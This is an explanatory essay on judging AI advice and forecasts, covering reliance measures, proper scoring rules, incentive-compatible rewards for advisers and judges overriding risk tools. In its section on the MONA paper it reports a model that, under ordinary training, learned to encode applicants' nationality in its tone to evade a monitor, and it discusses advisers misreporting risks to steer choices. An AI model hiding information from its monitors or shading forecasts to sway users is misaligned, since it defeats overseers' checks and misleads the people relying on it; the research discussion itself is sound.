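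A person who switches to the AI's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right scores 0.7 on the first measure. Keeping their own answer in 6 of the 10 cases where only they are right gives them 0.6 on the second. A perfect score is 1 on both. The method leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. Research groups use different labels. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that another scheme uses "beneficial over-reliance" for a switch from a wrong answer to right advice, which is labeled correct AI reliance in this table.

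The count makes sense for diagnosis, since the patient already has one disease or another when the person answers. It is harder to defend when the right answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If A leans towards medication but follows advice to have surgery, an evaluator using the count would record over-reliance if A suffers the complication and correct AI reliance if A recovers, even though A made the same choice on the same information.

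*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections to it. First, nobody can tell whether it was appropriate to rely on advice until the result is known. By this standard, a patient who sees the best doctor in the world and is unlucky has relied on the doctor inappropriately. Second, identical cases can get opposite verdicts. If two loan applications contain the same information and an AI system predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does, a lender who followed both predictions relied on the system appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

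They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, under which people should follow the AI when they could expect it to do better than they would. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, and that decision is still right even if this turns out to be the one case in 100,000 where the AI fails.

Fok and Weld also ask what information the expectation should be based on. A photographer who knows only that a camera's automatic exposure usually works should leave it on, but one who also knows that it struggles with snow should turn it off on a ski slope. The information could include the recommendation itself. If a system rarely raises false alarms but often misses problems, a person might accept its warnings and check the cases where it finds no problem.

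They give another example to show why the outcome-graded test can mislead. Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 categories, with help from an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The system's explanations let both of them recognise its right answers perfectly, so they accept those and otherwise rely on their own judgement. Their expected accuracy is

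Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both teams score almost perfectly on the outcome-graded test, but one is right 82% of the time and the other 55%. The test even counts as appropriate most cases where the person and the AI are both wrong, because the person has rejected a wrong recommendation.

Strategy-graded reliance doesn't distinguish Avery from Blake either, since both use the system's advice as well as possible. They differ in their skill at sorting images, which no measure of reliance can capture. Fok and Weld accept that overall performance is the better objective for judging a team. For judging how someone used advice, the argument from luck and identical loans supports the strategy-graded standard better than this example does.

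### Where the lost payoff goes

A person who follows an AI system too often may need different help from someone who follows it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these problems by measuring how much each one lowers the person's score. They compare that score with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows, in each case, how likely the person and the AI are to be right. They then work out the best score this decision-maker could get while following the AI as often as the person did.

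In an invented example, a person and an AI system disagree on ten yes-or-no questions worth 1 point each. Given the evidence, the AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of six questions and only a 20% chance on each of the other four.

| Policy | Times following the AI on the six | Times following the AI on the four | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 6 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Always follow whichever is likelier to be right | 6 | 0 | 8.6 |
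| Follow the AI seven times, in the seven best cases | 6 | 1 | 8.0 |
| What the person did | 5 | 2 | 6.6 |

Always following the AI would score 6.2, while always preferring the person's own answers would score 3.8. Perfect judgement about when to follow the AI could add 2.4 points to the higher score. The person loses 0.6 of those points (25%) by following the AI seven times instead of six, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person loses another 1.4 points (58%) by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Telling this person to trust the AI a little less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

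Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People in the experiment answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help than either people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers did not detectably improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. They fell short mostly because they accepted its answers on the wrong questions, so explanations that help people recognise its mistakes would be more useful than general warnings.

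The reanalysis also shows how hard it is to keep hindsight out of an ex-ante standard. Each test question was different, so the data couldn't show how often the AI would be right on questions exactly like any one of them. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treated the data as a complete description of the odds, which in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the right answers in advance. They therefore checked their conclusions with a second method that grouped similar cases and estimated the odds within each group. The conclusions held, but the size of the loss depends on which cases count as similar.

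### Training on expected value

Developers face the same choice when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make some actions more likely. They can reward an action for what later happened or for what an overseer expected of it at the time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the second approach, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for each step combines its immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and excludes rewards from later steps.

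They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. They tested MONA in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then had to accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

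With ordinary training, in which the reward for the final decision also reinforced the first step, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low for her income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money to spare. Its decisions scored better than they could have without using nationality, and it received almost no penalties. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

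When the researchers used results to set the overseer's estimate, the model they were training again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. They had a fixed copy of the model complete each application, and rewarded the rewritten text according to how well the copy's decision turned out. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have preferred the models that cheated.

A drawback of MONA is that the system learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance. In 2016 the Go-playing system AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled leading players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored it poorly at the time. In the surgery case, an overseer who hasn't seen A's test result would reward the system for recommending surgery, even though the system had good reason to recommend medication. Farquhar and colleagues advised against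 using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They intended it for systems that are far more capable than people and whose plans an overseer might be unable to check.

### When the adviser shapes the forecast

If the system explains its recommendation, which is the obvious way to help the overseer, it can influence the forecast by which others judge it. A system that estimates A's risk at 0.25 could tell both A and the overseer that it is 0.10. Surgery would then look like good advice to them, although the system's own estimate does not support it.

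Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes a system's incentive to influence its later rewards, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove the incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. They also say that it can't prevent misbehaviour within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. That is a serious limitation for advice, which often consists of a single reply.

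Consulting better forecasters might not solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well an action will turn out. But in the loan experiment, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hidden message without knowing it was there.

People can check forecasts in bulk, even when one result reveals very little. Suppose a hospital's AI system estimates a 10% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and all of them have the operation. If 25 suffer the complication, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because a true risk of 10% would produce 25 or more complications less than once in 50,000 such groups. The hospital can count this against the system without calling any particular recommendation bad just because the operation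 went wrong.

A developer could use the same records to correct an overseer's forecasts. Under MONA, the developer can do this only to a limited extent, because the more closely the forecasts follow results the system can influence, the more the original incentive to cheat returns.

Bulk checks also work only when someone observes the results. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. If the doctor doesn't order one, nobody finds out whether the patient had the disease. Likewise, a system that exaggerated the risks of knee surgery would persuade most patients to take medication, so there would be few operations that could show it was wrong.

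The check fails completely when an adviser makes its own forecast come true. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories comes to want them after seeing some. A system that predicted he would come to enjoy them would be right about him and every other user it changed in the same way.

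## Can one score serve people who value outcomes differently?

B and the hospital disagree about what a mobile knee is worth, but they agree that surgery succeeds nine times in ten. Evaluators might therefore avoid deciding whose values count by grading an AI system only on its probabilities, which are about facts, and leaving each user to combine them with their own payoffs. This would work if the same grade suited every user.

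Weather forecasters have used such grades for decades. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. A forecaster gives an event a probability p, and the evaluator sets y to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The score of a single forecast depends heavily on luck, so evaluators average the scores of many forecasts.

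### Why honest forecasts score best

A grade is of little use if forecasters can improve it by saying something they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is q but reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report doesn't affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

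Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting honest beliefs. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, such as the unsquared distance between the forecast p and the outcome y. Under that rule, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.3 would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.3 and 0.30 from reporting 0. Forecasters would therefore report only 0 or 1, and a user could not tell a 3% risk from a 30% risk because both would be reported as 0.

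Meteorologists sometimes use the "critical success index", which divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) simulated one forecaster who reported the true probabilities, one who halved them and one who doubled them. Each forecaster's highest index was 0.214. Their average Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125, which correctly ranked the forecaster who reported the true probabilities first.

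Proper scores ease the conflict between judging by results and judging by expectations, because a forecaster who is scored only on what happened still does best by reporting what could be expected beforehand.

Different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four organisations' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Trinity's logarithmic score was 0.587, while the agency's was infinitely bad because at least once it had given a probability of zero to something that happened. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that the logarithmic score implies a "value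 judgment" that such a forecast is "an unforgivable sin".

### Whose errors count

Selten's complaint applies more widely, because people act on forecasts and some errors hurt them more than others. In the cost-loss model, the simplest model of such a decision, a user can pay C for protection or go without it and risk losing 1. If the probability of that loss is p, going without protection has an expected loss of p, so the user should pay when p is greater than C. C is therefore the user's decision threshold. Loveday and colleagues give the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%.

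The same model applies to the knee patients. Medication avoids the surgical complication, which would lower either patient's score by 100 points. Medication scores 20 points below a full recovery for A and 5 points below for B, so A should choose it when the risk of the complication exceeds 0.20 and B when it exceeds 0.05. For the hospital, medication scores 100 points below a full recovery, so the threshold is 1.

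Suppose two AI systems forecast an event in four equally common kinds of case, whose true risks are 0.05, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.95. System 1 distinguishes the two low-risk cases but gives both high-risk cases a probability of 0.80. System 2 distinguishes the two high-risk cases but gives both low-risk cases a probability of 0.15.

| Measure (lower is better) | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.13875 | 0.1325 |
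| Average loss of a user with C = 0.10 | 0.0875 | 0.10 |
| Average loss of a user with C = 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average loss of a user with C = 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

System 2 has the better Brier score. Both scores include an unavoidable 0.1275, the average of q(1 − q) over the four cases. System 1's estimates differ from the true risk by 0.15 in two cases, which adds 0.01125, while System 2's differ by 0.10 in two cases, which adds 0.005.

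A user with a threshold of 0.10 should still choose System 1. Using its forecasts, this user goes without protection in the safest case, where the expected loss is 0.05, and pays 0.10 for protection in the other three. The average loss is (0.05 + 3 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.0875. System 2's forecasts are all above 0.10, so the user would pay 0.10 every time. A user with a threshold of 0.75 gains from System 2 because its forecasts show that one of the high-risk cases isn't risky enough to justify the cost of protection.

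Other popular scores wouldn't show the disagreement either. System 2 also has the better logarithmic score, 0.423 against 0.440, and both systems have the same error rate if each predicts the more likely result.

A theorem explains why no score can avoid taking sides. Schervish published a version in 1989, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended it to other kinds of forecast. It compares each user with someone who knows the future and pays for protection only when the event is coming. The difference between their losses is the user's regret:

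| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Above c, so the user pays | 0 | c |
| At or below c, so the user doesn't pay | 1 − c | 0 |

Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these regrets across users with different thresholds, up to a choice of scale:

score(p, y) = ∫ w(c) × regret(c, p, y) dc, with c running from 0 to 1

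Here w(c) is the weight on users whose threshold is c. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and the event doesn't happen. Every user with a threshold below 0.8 has protected themselves unnecessarily, for a regret of c. The integral of 2c from 0 to 0.8 is 0.8², or 0.64, which is the Brier score. If the event does happen, users with thresholds above 0.8 have gone without protection, and their weighted regrets add up to 0.2², or 0.04.

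The logarithmic score gives each user a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), where c is the risk at which that user would act. The weight is much larger near 0 and 1, so a user who would act at a 1% risk counts about 25 times as much as one who would act at 50%. An ordinary error rate puts all the weight on the 50% threshold.

Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much each user's errors count. System 1 is better for users with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, System 2 is better for those between 0.65 and 0.95, and everyone else does equally well with either. If all thresholds are weighted equally, System 2's total advantage is 2.25 times System 1's. A score that gave thresholds below 0.5 three times the weight of those above it would be as proper as the Brier score, but would rank System 1 first.

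Giving every threshold equal weight also differs from giving every person equal weight. If nine in ten of a hospital's patients have a threshold of 0.10 and the rest have a threshold of 0.75, the average loss is 0.124 with System 1 and 0.1325 with System 2. The hospital would need to know its patients' thresholds to choose the right score. It would also have to assume that a loss of 1 is equally bad for every patient. That is as hard to establish as whether Pettigrew's parent and non-parent measure their lives in the same units.

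Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, state the link between scores and values more generally, including for events with more than two outcomes and decisions with more than two options. A score is proper if and only if some payoff function generates it. To get a score from a payoff function, suppose that a person always takes the best action according to the forecast, and let the score be minus the resulting payoff. An honest forecast leads to the action with the highest expected payoff, so honesty gives the best expected score. To get a payoff function from a proper score, an evaluator can treat announcing a forecast as the action and minus the score as its payoff. A company that uses a proper score to grade its model "purely on accuracy" has therefore adopted a payoff function, even if nobody there could describe it.

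Calibration is one desirable property that holds for every user, however they value outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that events given a probability of 15% happen 15% of the time. Foster and Hart show that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no user with bounded payoffs could do better over the long run by systematically treating them as if they were different numbers. Both systems in the example are calibrated, so users can take either system's numbers at face value, but calibration isn't enough to choose between them. When System 2 gives a probability of 0.15, a user with a threshold of 0.10 is right to pay for protection. That user would still be better off with System 1, because it separates cases that System 2 combines.

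### When one forecast is better for everyone

Sometimes users don't need to agree on weights. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average regret against the user's threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user under every proper score. If the curves cross, different users have reason to choose different forecasters. On a Murphy diagram of the two systems, System 1's curve would be lower for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, System 2's would be lower between 0.65 and 0.95, and the curves would coincide elsewhere.

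A third system that distinguished all four cases would be at least as good as either of the others at every threshold. Its users would lose 0.0875 at a threshold of 0.10 and 0.425 at 0.75, the same as users of the better system at each threshold. More generally, a forecaster who has all of another's information plus more, and uses it ideally, is at least as good for everyone. A developer who can give a system better information may not need to decide whose errors matter most.

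Ehm and colleagues found that, over 186 quarters of forecasts of American recessions, professional forecasters had lower average regret at every threshold than a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The difference was clearly more than chance only for users with low thresholds. The professionals did better partly because they saw news from the current quarter, which the model didn't have.

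Such clear results may be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues also examined artificial data designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster was at least as good as the other for everyone in only 3 of the 45 pairs. One forecaster had the best score over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the best at some threshold.

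Meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Loveday and colleagues work, adjust automated thunderstorm forecasts by hand. Over the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23, their next-day forecasts were worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, but as good or better for everyone else, so the curves cross. The meteorologists had regularly kept probabilities just below 30% to match a separate outlook that described storms as "possible" rather than "likely". This improved the forecasts for people who act at 30% or above but worsened them for people who act slightly below it. An average Brier score would have combined the two effects in one number.

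### Recommendations have a threshold built in

An AI system that outputs only "buy protection" or "don't bother" has already applied somebody's risk threshold. Suppose a system calculates all four true risks exactly but shows users only a recommendation, which is to buy protection when the risk is above 0.50.

| User's threshold | Average loss if told the risk | Average loss if following the recommendation |
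|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.45 |

The recommendation is ideal for a user with a threshold of 0.50 but not for the other two. The user with a threshold of 0.10 would do better to ignore the system and always buy protection, which costs 0.10.

Categories have the same problem in a milder form. The Australian outlook, which the Bureau issues for users such as emergency services, has three categories, divided at roughly 10% and 30%. It works well for someone who acts at either of those probabilities. But a city that cancels its fireworks at a 60% chance of thunderstorms can't tell from "thunderstorms likely" whether the chance is 35% or 90%.

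A probability leaves the choice to the user, who may choose badly. Many people don't know their own threshold, and they may also misread the probability. Xu and Dean's loan manager acted on a reported 0.8 as if it were 0.67. A user of System 1 with a threshold of 0.75 who made the same mistake would never buy protection, and would lose 0.475 on average instead of 0.45. The extra loss of 0.025 equals what this user loses by having System 1 instead of System 2. A recommendation based on the right threshold would have prevented the extra loss from misreading.

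A judge decides on a court's behalf, so they shouldn't apply a personal threshold. But when the decision belongs to the user, an adviser can ask about their values and then give both a probability and a recommendation. From the same forecast of a 10% risk, it would recommend surgery to A and medication to B. The probability would let either of them notice if the adviser had misunderstood what they wanted.

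### When the adviser cares about the decision

A forecaster who cares only about a proper score does best by reporting honestly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also cares what the user does. In its example, a mayor plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain looks too likely. The forecaster she asks may be related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

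Suppose she will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above 0.4. She pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score), and the kickback is worth $10. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.3. An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and earns $79 on average. A report just above 0.4 has an expected score of about 0.22 and earns about $78 plus the $10 kickback, so the forecaster expects to make about $9 more by lying.

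Boutilier solves this by subtracting from the payment whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The forecaster then earns $78 in total by lying and $79 by telling the truth. Boutilier proves that, in this setting, a payment rule makes honesty the forecaster's best choice only if it is a proper score minus the forecaster's own gain.

The mayor can't subtract a kickback she doesn't know about. If she knows each of the forecaster's possible gains to within a range of $3, a lie can be worth at most $6. The forecaster is most tempted to lie when the forecast is close to the mayor's threshold, where the wrong choice does her the least harm. But a traveller using a booking assistant may not know what commission the company earns, or therefore how much to discount the assistant's advice.

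Experts may also refuse to participate if an honest forecast would prevent a decision they want, and paying them enough to participate can be expensive. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers who can't require a forecast to look for experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match the decision-maker's.

### When only the chosen option can be checked

The mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but if A chooses medication, nobody will find out how surgery would have gone. Scores that work well for forecasts can therefore encourage bad advice.

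Suppose A's adviser is graded by the Brier score on its forecast for whichever treatment A chooses. If A has surgery, an honest forecast of a 10% risk has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The result of medication is certain, so a forecast for it scores a perfect 0. The adviser can get that perfect score by telling A that surgery has a 30% risk. A then values surgery at 70 instead of its true 90, and chooses medication at 80. The false forecast is never scored because A doesn't have the operation.

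Paying advisers for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't remove the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this truthfully, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse option, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

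Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker gives each one some chance of being chosen. For example, a hospital could give one patient in 100 the treatment that looked worse, and multiply the adviser's score in those cases by 100. Forecasts for the rejected treatment would then count as much, on average, as if the hospital always tested them. But few patients would agree to a system that gives one in 100 of them a treatment everyone involved expects to be worse, and few hospitals should ask them to.

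### Tying the adviser's reward to the user's payoff

The alternative is to ask an expert for a recommendation and reward the expert for how well it turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which rewards make it best for the expert to recommend honestly. In the simplest version of their model, the expert recommends an option and predicts its outcome. The principal, who makes the decision, always follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert. The expert has no other stake in the decision, and the payment can't depend on what would have happened under another option.

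If the reward has to work whatever the expert believes about the options, then apart from some special cases it must have the form

reward = f(m) × u + g(m)

Here u is the principal's payoff from the outcome, and m is the average payoff the expert predicted. The multiplier f(m) can't be negative, and it can't fall as m rises. For a given prediction, the reward must therefore either rise linearly with the principal's payoff or not depend on it. Only a positive multiplier gives the expert a strict incentive to recommend the best option.

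Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays out the principal's payoff, and the price rises with each share the expert buys. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the principal can tell from the number of shares bought how well the expert expects the project to go. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best project.

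For positive payoffs, one of their rules reduces to

reward = m × u − m²/2

Suppose an expert predicts an average payoff of m from the recommended option but actually expects μ. The expert's expected reward is mμ − m²/2, which is highest when m equals μ, so the expert does best by predicting honestly. The expected reward is then μ²/2, so the expert should recommend the option with the largest μ.

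The table applies this rule to the knee patients, with payoffs divided by 100.

| Payoff function used in the reward | Expected reward for recommending surgery | Expected reward for recommending medication | Adviser's best recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.405 | 0.320 | Surgery |
| B's | 0.405 | 0.451 | Medication |
| Hospital's | 0.405 | 0 | Surgery |

An adviser who knows the exact odds can still give bad advice to someone who values outcomes differently from the hospital if the reward uses the hospital's payoffs. Evaluators have to choose a payoff function before they can calculate this reward, whereas they can use a forecast score without noticing how much weight it gives to different users.

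The reward also depends on luck in each case. For the same recommendation, A's adviser earns 0.495 if A recovers and loses 0.405 if A suffers the complication. Across many patients the luck evens out, and honest advice earns the most.

Such a reward can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about which option is best and about that option's expected payoff, but not about the probability of a particular outcome. For example, an option that is certain to pay 0.5 has the same expected payoff as one with an even chance of paying 1 or 0. A patient who wants to know which kind of option the expert has recommended needs another way to check.

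With several experts, the principal generally can't let any of them profit if the project fails, because an expert who had bet against the project would have a reason to recommend a bad option. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much they change the decision. B was going to choose medication anyway, but B's adviser still expects a reward of 0.451 for recommending it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's pay on what the principal would have been willing to pay beforehand to learn what that expert knows.

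### Making two advisers compete

Rewards of this kind require someone to write down the user's payoff function, which is often difficult. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a method that lets users keep their values private. Two advisers each forecast what would follow from every option. The user chooses an option and scores both advisers' forecasts for it. Each adviser's final result is their own score minus the other's, so the two results always sum to zero.

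If both advisers are honest, they tie whatever the user chooses, and neither gains by steering the user towards a predictable option. Suppose one adviser tells A that surgery has a 30% risk and the other gives the true figure, 10%. In one version of Hudson's method, the user believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so A has surgery. The dishonest adviser then loses, with an expected Brier score of 0.13 against the honest adviser's 0.09. If both say 30%, either could win by switching to 10%.

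Hudson proves that when neither adviser can do better by changing their own forecasts, the user chooses the best option by the user's own values, and both advisers are honest about that option. No other scoring method that treats all outcomes and all advisers alike can guarantee this. A and B could therefore consult the same two advisers under the same scoring method and rightly make different choices.

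The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both earned a commission on the same operation, subtracting one score from the other would not remove their shared reason to recommend it.

Hudson tested the method only in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes, and deliberately rewarded models during training for influencing the simulated user's choice. Models trained alone became more accurate about whichever option the user chose but eventually less accurate about the options as a whole, and the user's payoff stopped improving. When models competed, their accuracy and the user's payoff both kept rising. This held even when random changes within the model made the two forecasts differ, which is some evidence that the method can work when advisers disagree.

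Competition gives advisers only a weak reason to be honest about options the user rejects. The underlying score partly determines how wrong their forecasts about those options can be. With the logarithmic score, an adviser who calls a possible outcome impossible risks an infinite penalty if the rival can get the user to choose that option. The Brier score limits the penalty. Hudson notes that the best score for keeping these errors small depends on the user's preferences and on what the user believes about the options.

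## When a person rejects the advice: mistake or different values?

Two patients can hear the same honest forecast and rightly choose different treatments. A patient who rejects an AI's recommendation may therefore value the outcomes differently from whoever set the system's objective, or may have misjudged the odds, and the rejection alone doesn't show which.

Officials who overrule an AI system raise the same problem. Suppose a court's tool puts the chance that a 19-year-old defendant will be arrested again before trial at 40%. The court weighs harm as in the earlier bail example, with 1 for a needless detention and 3 for a harmful release, so its threshold for jail is 25% and the tool recommends jail. The judge thinks jail does three times as much harm to someone so young, which raises the threshold to 50%, and releases the defendant. A second judge accepts the court's weights but releases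 another 19-year-old with the same score because he is well dressed, which she takes to mean that his risk is only 10%. If both defendants are arrested again, the court's records will show the same error in both cases.

The first judge already agrees with the tool about the risk, so a more accurate tool wouldn't change the decision. The court would have to decide whether youth should affect the decision. The second judge needs better information about risk.

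### Judging people by one outcome

The best-known attempt to separate the two explanations concerns bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if a judge released them before trial, then simulated letting it choose whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.8%. With the same amount of crime, it could have cut the jail population by up to 42.0%.

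Some of the many apparent mistakes in these figures may instead reflect the judges' priorities. A judge who worries mainly about violence might jail someone who would certainly have come to court, and release someone unreliable but harmless. Scoring that judge only on missed hearings would be omitted payoff bias, the error of evaluating a decision-maker by one outcome when that person was also pursuing others.

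Kleinberg and his co-authors reduced the problem by choosing bail, where the law narrows what judges may consider. Sentencing would have been much harder to study because judges also weigh punishment and deterrence. The researchers then checked whether the algorithm's gains came at the expense of other things judges might care about. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did the share of African-Americans and Hispanics among those jailed. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) add that the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges' possible concern about defendants' jobs and marriages.

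If an algorithm does better than a judge on every outcome the judge might care about, it comes out ahead however those outcomes are weighted. This argument is strong, but it covers only recorded outcomes. For example, a judge who released defendants because they were caring for a sick parent would get no credit for it.

Even the legal aim is somewhat unclear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the judges could consider the risk of flight or re-arrest, but according to other work on the same courts, they could consider only whether the defendant would appear. A judge who worried about re-arrest might therefore be following the law or ignoring it, depending on which account is right.

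### The defendants nobody can check

Researchers can see whether a released defendant missed a hearing, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. They call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants whose files look alike, releases 60 and jails 40. Of the 60 released, 12 (20%) miss a hearing. If an evaluator assumes that the other 40 would have missed hearings at the same rate, the judge seems to have jailed people no riskier than those released. But the judge met all 100 and may have jailed the ones who said they were leaving town.

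Now suppose the court assigns cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants. This judge releases 80, and 20 of them miss a hearing. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 people this judge jailed would have missed one too, so if everyone in a group like this were released, between 20 and 40 people would miss a hearing. In the strict judge's group, 12 of the people released missed one, so between 8 and 28 of the 40 people jailed would have done the same, or 20% to 70%. That range is wide, but without the lenient judge's cases it would have been 0% to 100%.

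Kleinberg and his co-authors similarly used differences in leniency among judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about what the judges might have noticed that wasn't in the files.

Some patterns in judges' release decisions are hard to explain by values. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. If strict judges differed from lenient ones only in tolerating less risk, they would jail the same people plus the next riskiest. Instead, the additional people they jailed came from across the whole range of risk. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

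Replacing the judges with a model trained to predict their decisions, rather than the defendants' behaviour, would have reduced crime. The model keeps the weight judges usually give to the facts in the file and drops their reactions to everything else, such as a defendant's manner in court. On average, then, those reactions made the judges' predictions worse. Some of those reactions could still have been acts of mercy, which would count as errors if decisions were judged only by their effect on crime.

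### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

Kleinberg and his co-authors could at least assume that New York judges cared about missed hearings. Elsewhere, a tool may predict something its users don't regard as the point of the decision. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, call the gap between what decision-makers care about and what a tool predicts "outcome measurement error". They argue that researchers who ignore this gap will often accuse people of "under-reliance" (following advice too rarely) when those people have good reason to reject the advice.

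Their first case resembles the 19-year-old's. Risk tools often rate young defendants as high-risk because youth is linked to re-arrest. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less to blame. An evaluator who judges the advice by whether defendants are re-arrested will record many of these releases as failures to follow correct advice.

The second case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county adopted to help staff assess reports of child abuse and neglect. The tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Social workers told researchers that they overrode it partly because they were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now.

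Suppose one child is safe this week but has a 50% chance of entering foster care within two years because the family has long-standing problems. Another has a 10% chance of entering care but may be in danger tonight. A worker who can visit only one family today chooses the second, although the first child has the higher risk score. If the first child enters care 18 months later and the second never does, an evaluator will record two mistakes. But the second child may have stayed at home because the visit got the family help.

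This effect also distorts the data used to build such tools. If past investigations prevented harm, dangerous situations are recorded as having turned out well. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a model trained on those records will underestimate the risk in the cases that benefited most from attention. The model estimates how likely harm is given what workers usually did in the past, but workers need to know how likely it is under each option they have now.

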